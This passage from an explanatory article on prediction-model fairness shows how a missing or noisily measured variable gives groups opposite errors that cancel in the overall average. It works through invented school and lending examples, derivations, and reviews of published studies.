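# Omitted variables and group-level prediction errors: how an average error near zero can hide large, opposite errors across groups

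## What an average prediction error tells you and what it leaves out

A prediction model takes recorded facts about a person and estimates something nobody has measured yet, such as whether a borrower will repay, what grade a student will earn, or how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. People often judge a model by whether its average prediction over a large population matches the average result. A model can meet this standard and still predict too high for one group and too low for another, because the two errors cancel in the average. This can happen when the model lacks information that affects the result and differs between the groups. Statisticians call the missing information an omitted variable.

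The facts that go into a model are its *inputs*. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, calls them predictors and lists "feature", "independent variable" and "covariate" as other names. A model estimates an *outcome*, which machine-learning researchers more often call the target or the label. An outcome can be a quantity, such as an exam mark, or an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a loan default. For an event, the prediction is usually a probability, and the natural comparison is with how often the event occurs. Among borrowers with a predicted default risk of 10%, about one in ten should default.

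### The error and its sign

The *prediction error* for one person is the predicted value minus the actual value. A positive error is an over-prediction and a negative error is an under-prediction. For example, a pupil with a predicted mark of 60 who scores 54 has an error of +6. Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021) define the error this way in *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, although in places their commentary interprets the sign the opposite way. Much of the testing literature subtracts in the opposite order, and in medical statistics the calibration intercept, a common summary, is negative when a model over-predicts. In this report, a plus sign always means that the prediction was too high, whichever convention the original study followed.

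In this invented example, a school predicts each pupil's exam mark this year using only last year's mark. For the six pupils in the table, the best-fitting straight line predicts that each will get the same mark again.

| Pupil | Group | Predicted mark | Actual mark | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50 | 46 | +4 |
| 2 | A | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| 3 | A | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| 4 | B | 50 | 54 | −4 |
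| 5 | B | 60 | 66 | −6 |
| 6 | B | 70 | 75 | −5 |

The last column sums to zero, so the *overall mean error*, which is the prediction error averaged over everyone, is zero. A model with an overall mean error of zero is *calibrated on average*. The *group mean error*, which is the average error within one group, is +5 for group A and −5 for group B. The *error gap*, which is one group's mean error minus the other's, is 10 marks (A minus B).

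The two groups' mean errors are equal in size only because the groups have the same number of people. The overall mean error is the average of the group mean errors, weighted by each group's share of the population, so if it is zero, the smaller group must have the larger error. Suppose group A made up a tenth of the school and the gap were still 10 marks. Group A's mean error would be +9 and group B's −1, so someone who checked only group B would find almost nothing wrong.

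A stricter standard is that a model be *calibrated within groups*, meaning that at every predicted value, the average outcome in each group equals the prediction. The school's rule fails this standard. Pupils 2 and 5 both have a predicted mark of 60, but one scored 54 and the other scored 66. Their average is exactly 60, and the same thing happens at 50 and at 70, so the rule would pass a check at every predicted value if the check pooled the groups. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study scores with this pooled property and measure how far they fall short of it within groups. The usual objection to such a shortfall, as they describe it, is that two people with the same predicted risk face different true risks depending on their group, so decisions based on the score are less justified for one group than for the other.

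A model can have a mean error of zero for a group without being calibrated within it, because errors can also cancel inside the group. For example, the model may predict too high for weak pupils and too low for strong ones. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own audit method, which averages errors over small sets of similar cases.

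The overall mean error is still useful, especially when hospitals test a model on patients from a new place or period. A large error there is a warning that, for example, the disease may be rarer than it was where the researchers built the model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, treat the comparison of average prediction with average outcome as the least strict of four levels of calibration. The check means much less on data from the original population. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call it irrelevant in that setting, because the average predicted risk will match the event rate anyway. For an ordinary least-squares regression with a constant term, the algebra guarantees this match on the data used for fitting, no matter which variables are missing.

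The College Board, which runs the SAT admission test in the United States, published a large example in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019). The study predicted first-year college grades from SAT scores and high-school grades, with a separate regression at each of 171 colleges, so the mean error at every college was zero by definition. But the mean error was +0.11 grade points across about 97,000 men and −0.09 across about 127,000 women. Marini and colleagues regard differences of this size as minor, and they are not dramatic on a scale where the average student earns 3.03, but the overall mean error does not show them at all.

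Errors can also cancel across more than two groups. *Interpretable machine learning for self-reported reduced uncorrected visual acuity in school students* tested a model of poor eyesight on 7,118 pupils. Overall, the number of cases observed was 98.7% of the number predicted, so the average error was small. But the figure was about 91% among primary and vocational pupils, for whom the model over-predicted, and about 106% among senior high pupils, for whom it under-predicted. Neither these figures nor the SAT figures prove that an omitted variable is responsible. Marini and colleagues list omitted variables, such as the quality of early schooling, alongside other possible causes, such as differences in how strictly courses are graded, and note that the source is hard to isolate.

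### What it means to leave a variable out

An *omitted variable* is a factor that affects the outcome but is not one of the model's inputs. In the invented school, suppose every pupil in group B started private tutoring this year, nobody in group A did, and tutoring makes a difference of about 10 marks. The school keeps no record of tutoring, so its rule predicts each pupil's mark as if the pupil had received an average amount of it, which is too much for group A and too little for group B.

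The school cannot fix this problem by fitting its rule better, because the rule is already the best straight line through the data it has. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about hiring assessments. Someone who knows the job has to judge whether an assessment has left out opportunity, supervision or the way managers allocate tasks, because optimising over the recorded variables cannot show that they include the necessary information. A measure of fit compares only rules that use the available columns, so it cannot show that an important column was never collected.

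Recorded inputs can sometimes partly make up for a missing variable. A *proxy* is an input that carries information about a variable the model does not have. If tutored pupils also borrowed more library books, a count of library loans would bring some of the effect of tutoring into the predictions. Proxies can also cause problems. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers an applicant-scoring model that lacks a relevant feature more common among women, such as public service. Recorded features that vary with gender then stand in for the missing one. In an audit, changing only the signs of gender in an application can then change the score, even if the outcome data used to build the model were unbiased.

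### A wrong coefficient and a wrong group prediction

Readers who studied omitted variables in a statistics course probably learned about a different problem, which is that they distort a regression's coefficients. A regression multiplies each input by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose the outcome $y$ depends on a recorded input $x$ and an unrecorded one $z$, so that $y = a + bx + cz$ plus noise, and $z$ is higher by $f$, on average, for each extra unit of $x$. A regression of $y$ on $x$ alone then gives $x$ the coefficient $b + cf$ instead of $b$, because the coefficient includes part of the effect of $z$.

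Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks, an hour of tutoring adds 3, and pupils have on average half an hour more tutoring for each extra hour they study. A regression on study hours alone then gives $2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 3.5$ marks per hour. A pupil deciding whether to study longer needs the 2, because studying another hour does not by itself add any tutoring. For that pupil, 3.5 is too high by 1.5, a difference textbooks call omitted-variable bias. A teacher forecasting marks from study hours alone will do better with 3.5, because pupils who study longer also tend to have more tutoring.

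So a coefficient can misstate a causal effect and still predict well, even for each group. Suppose group B studies four hours more than group A and has two hours more tutoring, which is the amount its extra study hours would suggest. The rule then predicts a difference of 14 marks between the groups, which is the true difference ($2 \times 4 + 3 \times 2$).

Predictions for each group can also be wrong when the coefficient is right. In the six-pupil table, the coefficient on last year's mark is 1, and it stays 1 when tutoring is added to the regression, because the tutored and untutored pupils had the same marks last year. The example has no textbook omitted-variable bias, yet every prediction for group A is too high. Fu and colleagues report a similar simulation, in which the coefficient is right but the two groups' predictions are off by about one unit in opposite directions. Inspecting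 coefficients is therefore a poor way to look for group errors. These errors depend on whether the groups still differ in the missing variable after accounting for what can be predicted about it from the recorded inputs.

### Why the direction of the error matters

Modenesi and colleagues say they audit calibration because decisions are based on predicted values. For example, a bank might set interest rates by predicted default risk and lend to two equally large groups whose true default rates are 10% and 14%. If its model lacks the information that distinguishes the groups and predicts 12% for everyone, the first group has a mean error of +2 percentage points and pays the rate of a riskier borrower. The second group has a mean error of −2 points and pays too little for its risk. The bank has little reason to notice these errors because the expected total number of defaults is correct.

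Averaging the sizes of the errors without their signs would also hide the problem. In the school example, the average size is 5 marks in both groups, so the predictions would appear equally accurate for both by that measure.

In medicine, the direction of a prediction error affects who gets treated. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a validation of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. If treatment started at a predicted ten-year risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which over-predicted risk, would select 206. The paper notes that over-prediction leads to overtreatment and under-prediction to undertreatment. An overall mean error can detect over-prediction like this because the errors don't cancel out. A model whose errors cancel across groups would lead to overtreatment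 of some patients and undertreatment of others, even though the total number treated might look about right.

An over-prediction can help or harm someone, depending on how the prediction is used. A student benefits from a predicted grade that is too high, at least at admission, but a borrower is harmed by a predicted default risk that is too high. Which group the error favours also has to be determined from data. In the SAT figures, it favours men. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, compared Black and white students at three colleges and found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines at two of them. At the third, the common prediction was too high for Black students, which favoured them in admission.

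Cleary counted a test as biased for a group if it made "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for the group's members. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how that idea and its rivals anticipated the fairness criteria used in machine learning today. Psychologists still argue over how large such errors are and whom they favour, as Aguinis and Culpepper describe in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*. Sackett, Laczo and Lippe had already treated missing inputs as a separate problem in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors* (2003). The formulation used here comes from Fu and colleagues, who assumed accurate and representative training data, measured bias by the error gap, and showed that omitting variables can be enough to produce such a gap.

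The first step is to derive the size and direction of the group errors, which follow from a few quantities that an analyst can write down. The derivation shows which measures would reveal the errors and which would miss them. The analyst can then audit an actual model using the right measures and enough people in each group to get a meaningful result. If the audit finds a gap, the next step is to diagnose its cause, since faulty outcome data can produce the same gap as a missing variable. Repair comes last because a remedy that suits one of these causes can make the other worse.

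## Why leaving out a variable gives groups opposite errors

In the six-pupil school, the two groups were the same size, and last year's mark carried no information about tutoring. Real data rarely have either feature. When groups differ in size, or when a recorded input partly predicts the missing variable, the errors change in size and can change direction. A short derivation for a straight-line model gives the errors in all these cases, and most of its logic applies to other kinds of model.

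### Fitting a line without one of its variables

Let the outcome depend on a recorded input $X_1$ and an unrecorded variable $X_2$:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \text{noise}$$

The noise averages zero at every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and also within each group. If it averaged higher in one group, some other cause of the outcome would differ between the groups, and that cause would be another omitted variable.

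An analyst with no data on $X_2$ fits the line $\hat Y = g_0 + g_1X_1$ by least squares, choosing the $g_0$ and $g_1$ that minimize the average squared prediction error. We assume the analyst has unlimited data, so none of the errors below come from an unlucky sample.

The constant $g_0$ is enough to make the overall mean error zero. If the predictions were too high by $m$ on average, lowering $g_0$ by $m$ would reduce the average squared error by $m^2$. The least-squares line already minimizes the average squared error, so $m$ must be zero, no matter how many relevant variables are missing.

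The slope takes one more quantity. Let

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)},$$

which is how many extra units of $X_2$ go with each extra unit of $X_1$, on average, across the whole population. In the earlier example of study hours and tutoring, $d$ was half an hour. As in that example, the least-squares slope is $g_1 = b_1 + b_2d$. Putting this slope and the matching constant into the line and rearranging gives

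$$\hat Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2\hat X_2, \qquad \hat X_2 = \bar X_2 + d\,(X_1 - \bar X_1),$$

where the bars mark averages over everyone. Fitting the line without $X_2$ therefore amounts to using the true equation with an estimate in place of $X_2$, namely the best straight-line estimate that $X_1$ allows. Subtracting the actual outcome leaves the prediction error:

$$\hat Y - Y = b_2(\hat X_2 - X_2) - \text{noise}$$

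Apart from noise, each person's prediction error is $b_2$ times the error in the estimate of their $X_2$. If $b_2$ is positive, predictions are too low for people whose $X_2$ is higher than expected from their $X_1$.

Averaging within each group removes the noise. Write $\Delta_1$ for the average of $X_1$ in group A minus its average in group B, and $\Delta_2$ for the same difference in $X_2$. The error gap, A minus B, is then

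$$\text{error gap} = b_2\,(d\,\Delta_1 - \Delta_2).$$

The term $d\,\Delta_1$ is the difference in $X_2$ expected from the groups' difference in $X_1$, and $\Delta_2$ is their actual difference in $X_2$. Fu and colleagues derive the same expression.

The groups' sizes determine how the gap divides between them. If group A makes up a share $p$ of the population, its mean error is $(1-p)$ times the gap and group B's is $-p$ times the gap. The signs are opposite and, as in the school example, the smaller group has the larger error. For a given gap, the larger of the two errors is smallest when the groups are equal in size, although Fu and colleagues call this the worst case because both errors then have the same magnitude. As a group shrinks, its mean error approaches the whole gap.

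If the analyst included $X_2$, the prediction error would be only noise, and both group mean errors would be zero, even if the groups had very different inputs and one was tiny. In a model with all the relevant variables, inputs correlated with group membership don't bias the group averages. Fu and colleagues stress this because many people assume that such inputs must bias a model's predictions.

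With several recorded inputs, $\hat X_2$ becomes the best linear estimate from all of them, and the rest of the argument stays the same. If several variables are missing, the gap is the sum of their contributions, which can reinforce or offset one another.

### The two-group example

Take a population in which group A makes up 20% and group B 80%, and let

$$Y = 10 + 2X_1 + 4X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

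The missing variable $X_2$ averages 2 in group A and 1 in group B. The recorded input $X_1$ is unrelated to $X_2$ and to group membership, so $d = 0$ and $\Delta_1 = 0$.

Since $X_1$ doesn't help estimate $X_2$, everyone's estimated $X_2$ is the overall average, $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. The fitted line is therefore $\hat Y = 14.8 + 2X_1$. Someone with $X_1 = 5$ gets a prediction of 24.8 in either group, but the actual average at that input is 28 in group A and 24 in group B. The mean errors are −3.2 for group A and +0.8 for group B at every value of $X_1$.

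The formula gives these numbers. The gap is $4 \times (0 - 1) = -4$, so the mean error is $0.8 \times (-4) = -3.2$ in group A and $-0.2 \times (-4) = +0.8$ in group B. The weighted average is $0.2 \times (-3.2) + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0$. The line also passes a stricter pooled check, because the people with a prediction of 24.8 have an average outcome of 24.8, even though group A, a fifth of the people, has a mean error four times as large as group B's and in the opposite direction.

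### When a recorded input stands in for the missing one

Now suppose $X_1$ is a proxy whose average is 2 higher in group A than in group B. Its variance within each group is 0.64, and within each group it is still unrelated to $X_2$. Across the whole population, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now correlated, but only because group A has a higher average of both.

The total variance of $X_1$ is the variance within groups plus the variance between the group averages. The between-group part is $p(1-p)\Delta_1^2 = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 2^2 = 0.64$, so the total is 1.28. The covariance comes entirely from the group averages and is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.32$. Dividing the covariance by the total variance gives $d = 0.25$, so the gap is $4 \times (0.25 \times 2 - 1) = -2$. The mean errors are −1.6 for group A and +0.4 for group B, half their previous size.

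The mean errors halve because exactly half the variance of $X_1$ lies between the groups. A high $X_1$ suggests that someone belongs to group A and therefore has a high $X_2$, but it is an imperfect sign because $X_1$ also varies within each group. If the within-group variance shrank towards zero, $X_1$ would indicate group membership almost perfectly and the mean errors would disappear, even though group membership is not an input to the model.

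A relationship between $X_1$ and $X_2$ within the groups also changes the groups' errors. In the table, only the covariance within each group varies, and the other numbers are the same as in the proxy version.

| Covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ within each group | $d$ | Mean error, group A | Mean error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.64 | −0.25 | −4.8 | +1.2 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
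| 0.64 | 0.75 | +1.6 | −0.4 |

The errors are zero when the covariance is 0.32. At that value, one extra unit of $X_1$ goes with an average of half a unit more of $X_2$ among people in the same group ($0.32 / 0.64$). The group averages differ in the same proportion, since group A has 2 more units of $X_1$ and 1 more of $X_2$. In general, when the groups differ in average $X_1$, the errors are zero if the slope of $X_2$ on $X_1$ within groups equals the slope between the group averages.

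At a covariance of 0.64 the errors reverse. Within a group, someone with 2 more units of $X_1$ typically has 2 more units of $X_2$, but group A as a whole has only 1 more. The line therefore over-predicts for group A, because its predictions reflect more $X_2$ than the group has. An analyst who assumed that the model under-predicts for group A because the group has more of a beneficial missing variable would get the direction wrong. A negative covariance gives an error larger in size than having no proxy at all (−4.8 versus −3.2).

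A gap can appear even when the groups have the same average $X_2$. If $\Delta_2$ is zero, the difference in $X_1$ is still 2, and the within-group covariance is 0.32, then $d$ is 0.25, the gap is $4 \times (0.25 \times 2 - 0) = +2$, and the mean errors are +1.6 and −0.4. The model in effect estimates a higher $X_2$ for group A because its $X_1$ is higher, although the groups' average $X_2$ is the same. So comparing the groups' averages of the missing variable is not a reliable test for this problem.

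A group's mean error is nonzero unless $d\,\Delta_1 = \Delta_2$, as Fu and colleagues state in one proposition. Their preceding proposition is too strict because it says the mean error is nonzero unless the groups have the same average of both variables. The third row of the table is a counterexample.

If the groups are alike in both variables, both terms are zero, so leaving a variable out reduces accuracy without creating a gap between groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports this pattern in simulated data, using several measures of fairness between groups. Omitting a variable generally created no disparity when the data had no other bias, but could affect fairness when it did.

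### When the population changes

The errors cancel only for the population that the analyst used for fitting. If the analyst applies the first line, $14.8 + 2X_1$, to a population where group A makes up 50% of people and nothing within each group changes, the groups' mean errors are still −3.2 and +0.8, but the overall mean error is now $0.5 \times (-3.2) + 0.5 \times 0.8 = -1.2$. This can happen when a hospital adopts a kidney-function equation developed on patients with a different mix of groups.

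Someone who sees only the overall mean error of −1.2 might conclude that outcomes are higher in the new place and raise every prediction by 1.2. This would return the overall mean error to zero, but group A's mean error would be −2 and group B's would be +2. The correction would therefore make predictions better for group A and worse for group B.

The reverse can also happen, with an overall error appearing as the gap between groups closes. In the original mix, suppose that group A's average $X_2$ falls from 2 to 1, the same as group B's. The old line still uses an estimate of 1.2 for everyone, so the mean error is now $4 \times (1.2 - 1) = +0.8$ in both groups and overall. An analyst who monitored only the overall error would have missed the groups' opposite errors and would notice a problem only after the gap had closed.

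### Models that are not straight lines

Many prediction models are more flexible than a line. The best any model can do with the recorded inputs $X$, if the aim is a small squared error, is to predict the average outcome among people with those inputs, which statisticians write as $E[Y \mid X]$. For a member of group A, the relevant average is $E[Y \mid X, A]$, the average among members of A with the same inputs. So if a model predicts $E[Y \mid X]$ exactly, a group's mean error is the average, over its members, of

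$$E[Y \mid X] - E[Y \mid X, \text{group}].$$

With two groups, the pooled average at any given $X$ is a mixture of the two group averages, weighted by each group's share of the people with that $X$. Write $q(X)$ for group A's share there. The expected error at that point is

$$-(1-q(X))\,\big(E[Y \mid X, A] - E[Y \mid X, B]\big)$$

for a member of A, and $q(X)$ times the same difference for a member of B. The errors cancel at every value of the inputs, so a more flexible group-blind model won't remove them. In the two-group example, $q$ is 0.2 everywhere and the difference is 4, which gives −3.2 and +0.8 again.

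The errors disappear at a given $X$ if group membership adds nothing to the prediction there, or if everyone with that $X$ belongs to one group. A more flexible model can reduce the errors by making better use of $X$ as a proxy for group membership. In the two-group example with $d = 0.25$, suppose that $X_1$ is normally distributed and independent of $X_2$ within each group. A model that predicts $E[Y \mid X_1]$ has mean errors of about −1.14 and +0.28, compared with −1.6 and +0.4 for the straight line. Part of the line's error came from its shape and the rest from the missing information, which no choice of model can supply.

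Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, relate these errors to accuracy. They study yes-or-no outcomes and compare a model with an ideal predictor that uses both the inputs and the group. They prove that a group's average calibration error is at most a constant times the square root of the model's shortfall in accuracy, divided by the group's share of the population. A model nearly as accurate as the ideal predictor must therefore be nearly calibrated within large groups, even if nobody designed it to be.

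The guarantee is weak for small groups because a large error in a small group can reduce overall accuracy so little that it goes unnoticed. In the two-group example, knowing the group would lower the mean squared error by $0.2 \times 3.2^2 + 0.8 \times 0.8^2 = 2.56$. If group A were only 1% of the population, knowing the group would lower it by just 0.16, even though group A's mean error would be −3.96.

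Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing inputs from a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicted whether each of 48,842 people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Removing only the group variable changed little, and the confidence intervals for the two groups' actual outcomes still overlapped at every score. Leaving out group membership does little damage when the remaining inputs carry the relevant information. As they used fewer features, however, the groups' outcomes at the same score moved further apart. This pattern fits the derivation, although their measure ignores the direction of the difference and so does not show which group the predictions favoured.

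*Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) proves the direction of the errors for models that estimate how severe a patient's disease is from what a clinic observes over time. Some groups first see a doctor when they are already sicker. A model that ignores this will under-predict severity for those groups and over-predict it for groups that arrive earlier in the disease. The proof does not assume a linear relationship, but it does require that a group that starts sicker make up a steadily larger share of patients at each higher level of starting severity. According to the paper, other disparities working in the opposite direction could cancel the effect.

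Outside straight-line models, a difference in the spread of the missing variable alone can give groups opposite errors, even if its average is the same in each group. Suppose the risk of default is 1%, 5% or 25% when $X_2$ is 0, 1 or 2, and a bank has no useful inputs. Everyone in group A has $X_2 = 1$, while half of group B has 0 and half has 2. Both groups average 1, but group A's default rate is 5% and group B's is 13%. With equal group sizes, the bank predicts 9% for everyone, which is 4 percentage points too high for group A and 4 points too low for group B.

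### Simulated groups and three problems in the numbers

Fu and colleagues tested the effect on simulated data with two groups of 10,000 people each. The recorded input $X_1$ has the same distribution in both groups, but the missing variable $X_2$ averages 1 in one group and 3 in the other. In the linear case, the outcome is $-2 + X_1 + X_2$ plus noise. For yes-or-no outcomes, the same sum determines the probability. The table shows their results for models that used only $X_1$, with signs converted so that a plus means over-prediction.

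| How the outcome arises | Model | Mean error, low-$X_2$ group | Mean error, high-$X_2$ group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear regression | +1.01 | −1.01 |
| Logistic | Logistic regression | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| Probit | Probit regression | +0.23 | −0.22 |
| Linear | Random forest | +0.49 | −0.49 |

For the logistic and probit rows, errors are in units of probability, so 0.18 means 18 percentage points. In every row, the overall mean error was below 0.002. When the same models had both inputs, the group mean errors fell to about 0.001 in size.

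The signs needed converting because the published table reverses Fu and colleagues' own definition of error. It has a positive number for the high-$X_2$ group, which can't be right given their settings. In the linear case, outcomes average 0 in one group and 2 in the other. Since $X_1$ has the same distribution in both groups, the line predicts an average of 1 for both, so the group that averages 2 must have a negative error.

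The same reasoning casts doubt on the random forest result. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. On new data, any model, however complicated, that receives only $X_1$ must give these two groups the same average prediction. With an overall mean error of zero, the forest's errors should therefore be about +1 and −1, but Fu and colleagues report errors half that size.

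They likely scored the forest on the same data they had used to train it. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) notes that random forests commonly fit their training data far better than new data. *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data* (2024) explains that each training case is missing from about 36.8% of the resamples. The trees trained on the other resamples can partly memorise that case's outcome. If they memorised it perfectly, only the remaining 36.8% of trees would contribute an error, and the group mean errors would be about ±0.37. The reported ±0.49 is much closer to that than to ±1. Anyone who checks a flexible model on its own training data could likewise find half the true gap or less.

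Fu and colleagues' algebraic proof for probit regression, which uses the normal curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability, has a different problem. The proof assumes that $X_2$ has the same variance within each group as in the whole population. But the population variance also includes the spread between the group averages, so the two can be equal only when every group has the same average $X_2$, which leaves no group difference to explain. The conclusion still holds, because the argument from $E[Y \mid X]$ does not need this assumption and the probit simulation shows clear opposite errors.

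Two further simulations add squares and a product of the two inputs to the equation, making the relationship curved. Fu and colleagues fitted a straight-line model with both $X_1$ and $X_2$ and report group mean errors of about ±0.38. They present this as evidence that the wrong shape of model can cause the problem even when no variable is missing. With their stated settings, however, the group mean errors of this model are exactly zero. A straight-line model with $X_1$ alone should have errors of ±4.5, but they report ±1.01, the same as in the linear case. The published rows probably come from other settings or contain a mistake.

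A smaller example proves that the general claim about curvature is still true. Let the outcome be $X^2$. Everyone in group B has $X = 0$, while half of group A has $X = -1$ and half has $X = 1$. With equal group sizes, the best straight line is flat at 0.5. It is 0.5 too low for everyone in group A and 0.5 too high for everyone in group B, even though the model includes $X$, the only input that matters. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) describes left-out polynomial terms as effectively omitted variables. Treating $X^2$ as the missing variable in the formula gives the same result, a gap of $1 \times (0 - 1) = -1$, which splits into −0.5 and +0.5.

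In this example, the model errs at particular values of $X$, and the groups differ in how many of their members have those values. Modenesi and colleagues list this as one of two ways a gap can arise. In the other, the model errs differently for members of the two groups who are otherwise alike. An analyst can account for a curve by adding a squared term to the model, but needs new information to account for a missing variable.

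### A noisy measurement as a partial omission

Organisations often record the variable that matters, but imprecisely. An exam measures knowledge, for instance, but the same student would score differently on another day. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that this random measurement error, called feature noise, also gives groups opposite prediction errors. This happens even when both groups have unlimited data, the outcome data are correct, the same equation holds for both groups, and everyone's measurement is equally noisy.

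A noisy score deserves less weight than a precise one. In a Stanford AI Lab blog post, Khani explains this with an invented city that tests job applicants. If skill averages −1 and the exam noise is as large as the variation in skill, the best estimate of an applicant's skill is halfway between the exam score and the average, so someone who scores 1 has an expected skill of 0. The best estimate would be the score itself if the exam were perfectly precise, and the average for everybody if the exam were pure noise.

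Suppose the outcome is $\alpha + \beta z$, where $z$ is the true value of the feature, and the analyst has only $z$ plus noise. Let $\lambda$ be the noise variance divided by the total variance of the recorded feature. Least squares gives the recorded feature a coefficient of $(1-\lambda)\beta$, which is closer to zero than the true $\beta$, and a group-blind model then has a group mean error of

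$$-\lambda\beta\,(\text{group average of } z - \text{overall average of } z).$$

When $\beta$ is positive, the predictions are too low for a group whose average is above the overall average and too high for a group whose average is below it. Collecting data on more people doesn't help, because every new record is as noisy as the old ones.

Khani and Liang illustrate this with two groups in which the outcome equals $z$. The first group averages 1 with a variance of 0.5, the second averages 4 with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 1. They describe the second group as twice as common, but their figures for the total variance, $8/3$, and the fitted constant, $6/11$, are correct only if the first group makes up two thirds of the population, and they later treat it as the majority. With that mix, the overall average is 2 and $\lambda = 1/(8/3 + 1) = 3/11$. The mean error is $+3/11$ for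 the first group and $-6/11$ for the second, which is half the size, so the errors average to zero across the population.

As the noise grows, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the recorded feature becomes useless, so leaving a variable out is the extreme case of measuring it badly. In the two-group example, suppose the analyst records $X_2$ with noise whose variance equals the variance of $X_2$ across the population, so that $\lambda = 0.5$. If $X_1$ is unrelated to everything else, the groups' mean errors are −1.6 and +0.4. Both would be zero if $X_2$ were measured perfectly, and twice as large, at −3.2 and +0.8, if it were left out.

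Khani and Liang tested this on three real datasets, one of which they split in two ways. They scaled all the inputs and outcomes to a standard deviation of 1. They ran each experiment 100 times and scored the models on a held-back fifth of the data. In one experiment, they added the same amount of random noise to every input except group membership. In the other, they removed the inputs one by one in random order, by adding so much noise to each that nothing useful remained.

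| Data | Outcome | Groups | Difference in average outcome (standard deviations) | Error gap as inputs get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 US communities | Violent crime rate | Higher or lower share of white residents | 1.10 | Grows |
| 20,798 law students | Final grade average | Race | 0.87 | Grows |
| 20,798 law students | Final grade average | Sex | 0.005 | Stays near zero |
| 649 secondary-school pupils | Final grade | Sex | 0.26 | Grows |

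The overall mean error stayed at zero. The gap grew for every pair of groups with clearly different averages, but stayed near zero for male and female law students, who are almost identical in the data. The paper's introduction describes the law school data as unaffected by noise, but this is true only of the split by sex. These experiments are a demanding test of the theory because the real relationships are not linear and may differ between groups, as Khani and Liang acknowledge.

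The fourth column also shows how large each gap becomes once every input is useless. A group-blind model then predicts the overall average for everyone, so the error gap equals the difference between the groups' average outcomes. White students make up 86% of the law school data. In that case, the mean error would be about 0.12 standard deviations for white students and about 0.75, in the opposite direction, for everyone else.

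Khani and Liang also tested models on reweighted data in which both groups had the same average inputs and outcomes. The group-blind model's gap disappeared immediately, because it depends on how much the groups differ in the population where the model is used. A group-aware model can remove the gap in the original population, but it carries the old group differences into the new one.

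## Which measures reveal the errors and which miss them

An auditor usually already has an accuracy score, a measure of how well the model ranks people, a calibration plot, and perhaps error rates for each group. Most of these measures barely change when there is an error gap between groups. Error rates do differ between groups, but often for reasons unrelated to prediction errors.

### Squared error

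The mean squared error is the average of the squared prediction errors. Within one group, it equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the group's mean error. If the overall mean error is zero, the group mean errors are $(1-p)$ times the gap and $-p$ times the gap, so their squares contribute

$$p(1-p)^2\,\text{gap}^2 + (1-p)p^2\,\text{gap}^2 = p(1-p)\,\text{gap}^2.$$

In the two-group example, the gap between the groups' mean errors contributes $0.16 \times 16 = 2.56$ to the mean squared error. The rest comes from the spread of errors within the groups. If the errors within each group have a standard deviation of 12, the mean squared error is $144 + 2.56 = 146.56$, and the gap accounts for only 1.7% of it. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 20, the model explains 63.4% of their variance, compared with 64% if there were no gap. An analyst comparing two models could easily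 attribute this difference to chance. With these group sizes and this spread, the gap would have to reach 10 units, with a mean error of −8 for group A, to make up a tenth of the mean squared error.

Calculating the root mean squared error separately for each group helps little. It is 12.4 in group A and 12.0 in group B, so the predictions look almost equally accurate. Because squaring removes the signs, these values don't show whether the predictions in each group tend to be too high or too low.

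### Ranking scores

For yes-or-no outcomes, the most common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen person who has the event than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, halving all of them leaves it unchanged. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) criticise its use in medicine for this reason in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

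Shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount changes the order only in pairs with one person from each group. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes the AUC as an average over pairs within each group and pairs across groups, weighted by the number of pairs. If group A makes up 20% of people and both groups have the same event rate, 68% of the pairs are within a group, so their order cannot change.

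The changes in the remaining 32% mostly cancel. Suppose the scores are correct log-odds (a rescaling of risk), are normally distributed with the same spread in people with and without the event, and give an AUC of 0.80. Raising every score in group A by half a standard deviation turns a true risk of 10% into a predicted risk of about 17%. The chance that a person in group A with the event outranks a person in group B without it rises from 80% to 88%, while the chance that a person in group B with the event outranks a person in group A without it falls to 69%. The overall AUC falls from 0.800 to 0.795. If group A were 5% of the population, it would fall to 0.799.

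The two cross-group figures, 88% and 69%, expose the shift. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposed this type of figure as a fairness measure called xAUC. But the two figures can also differ when the predictions are right and one group has a higher event rate.

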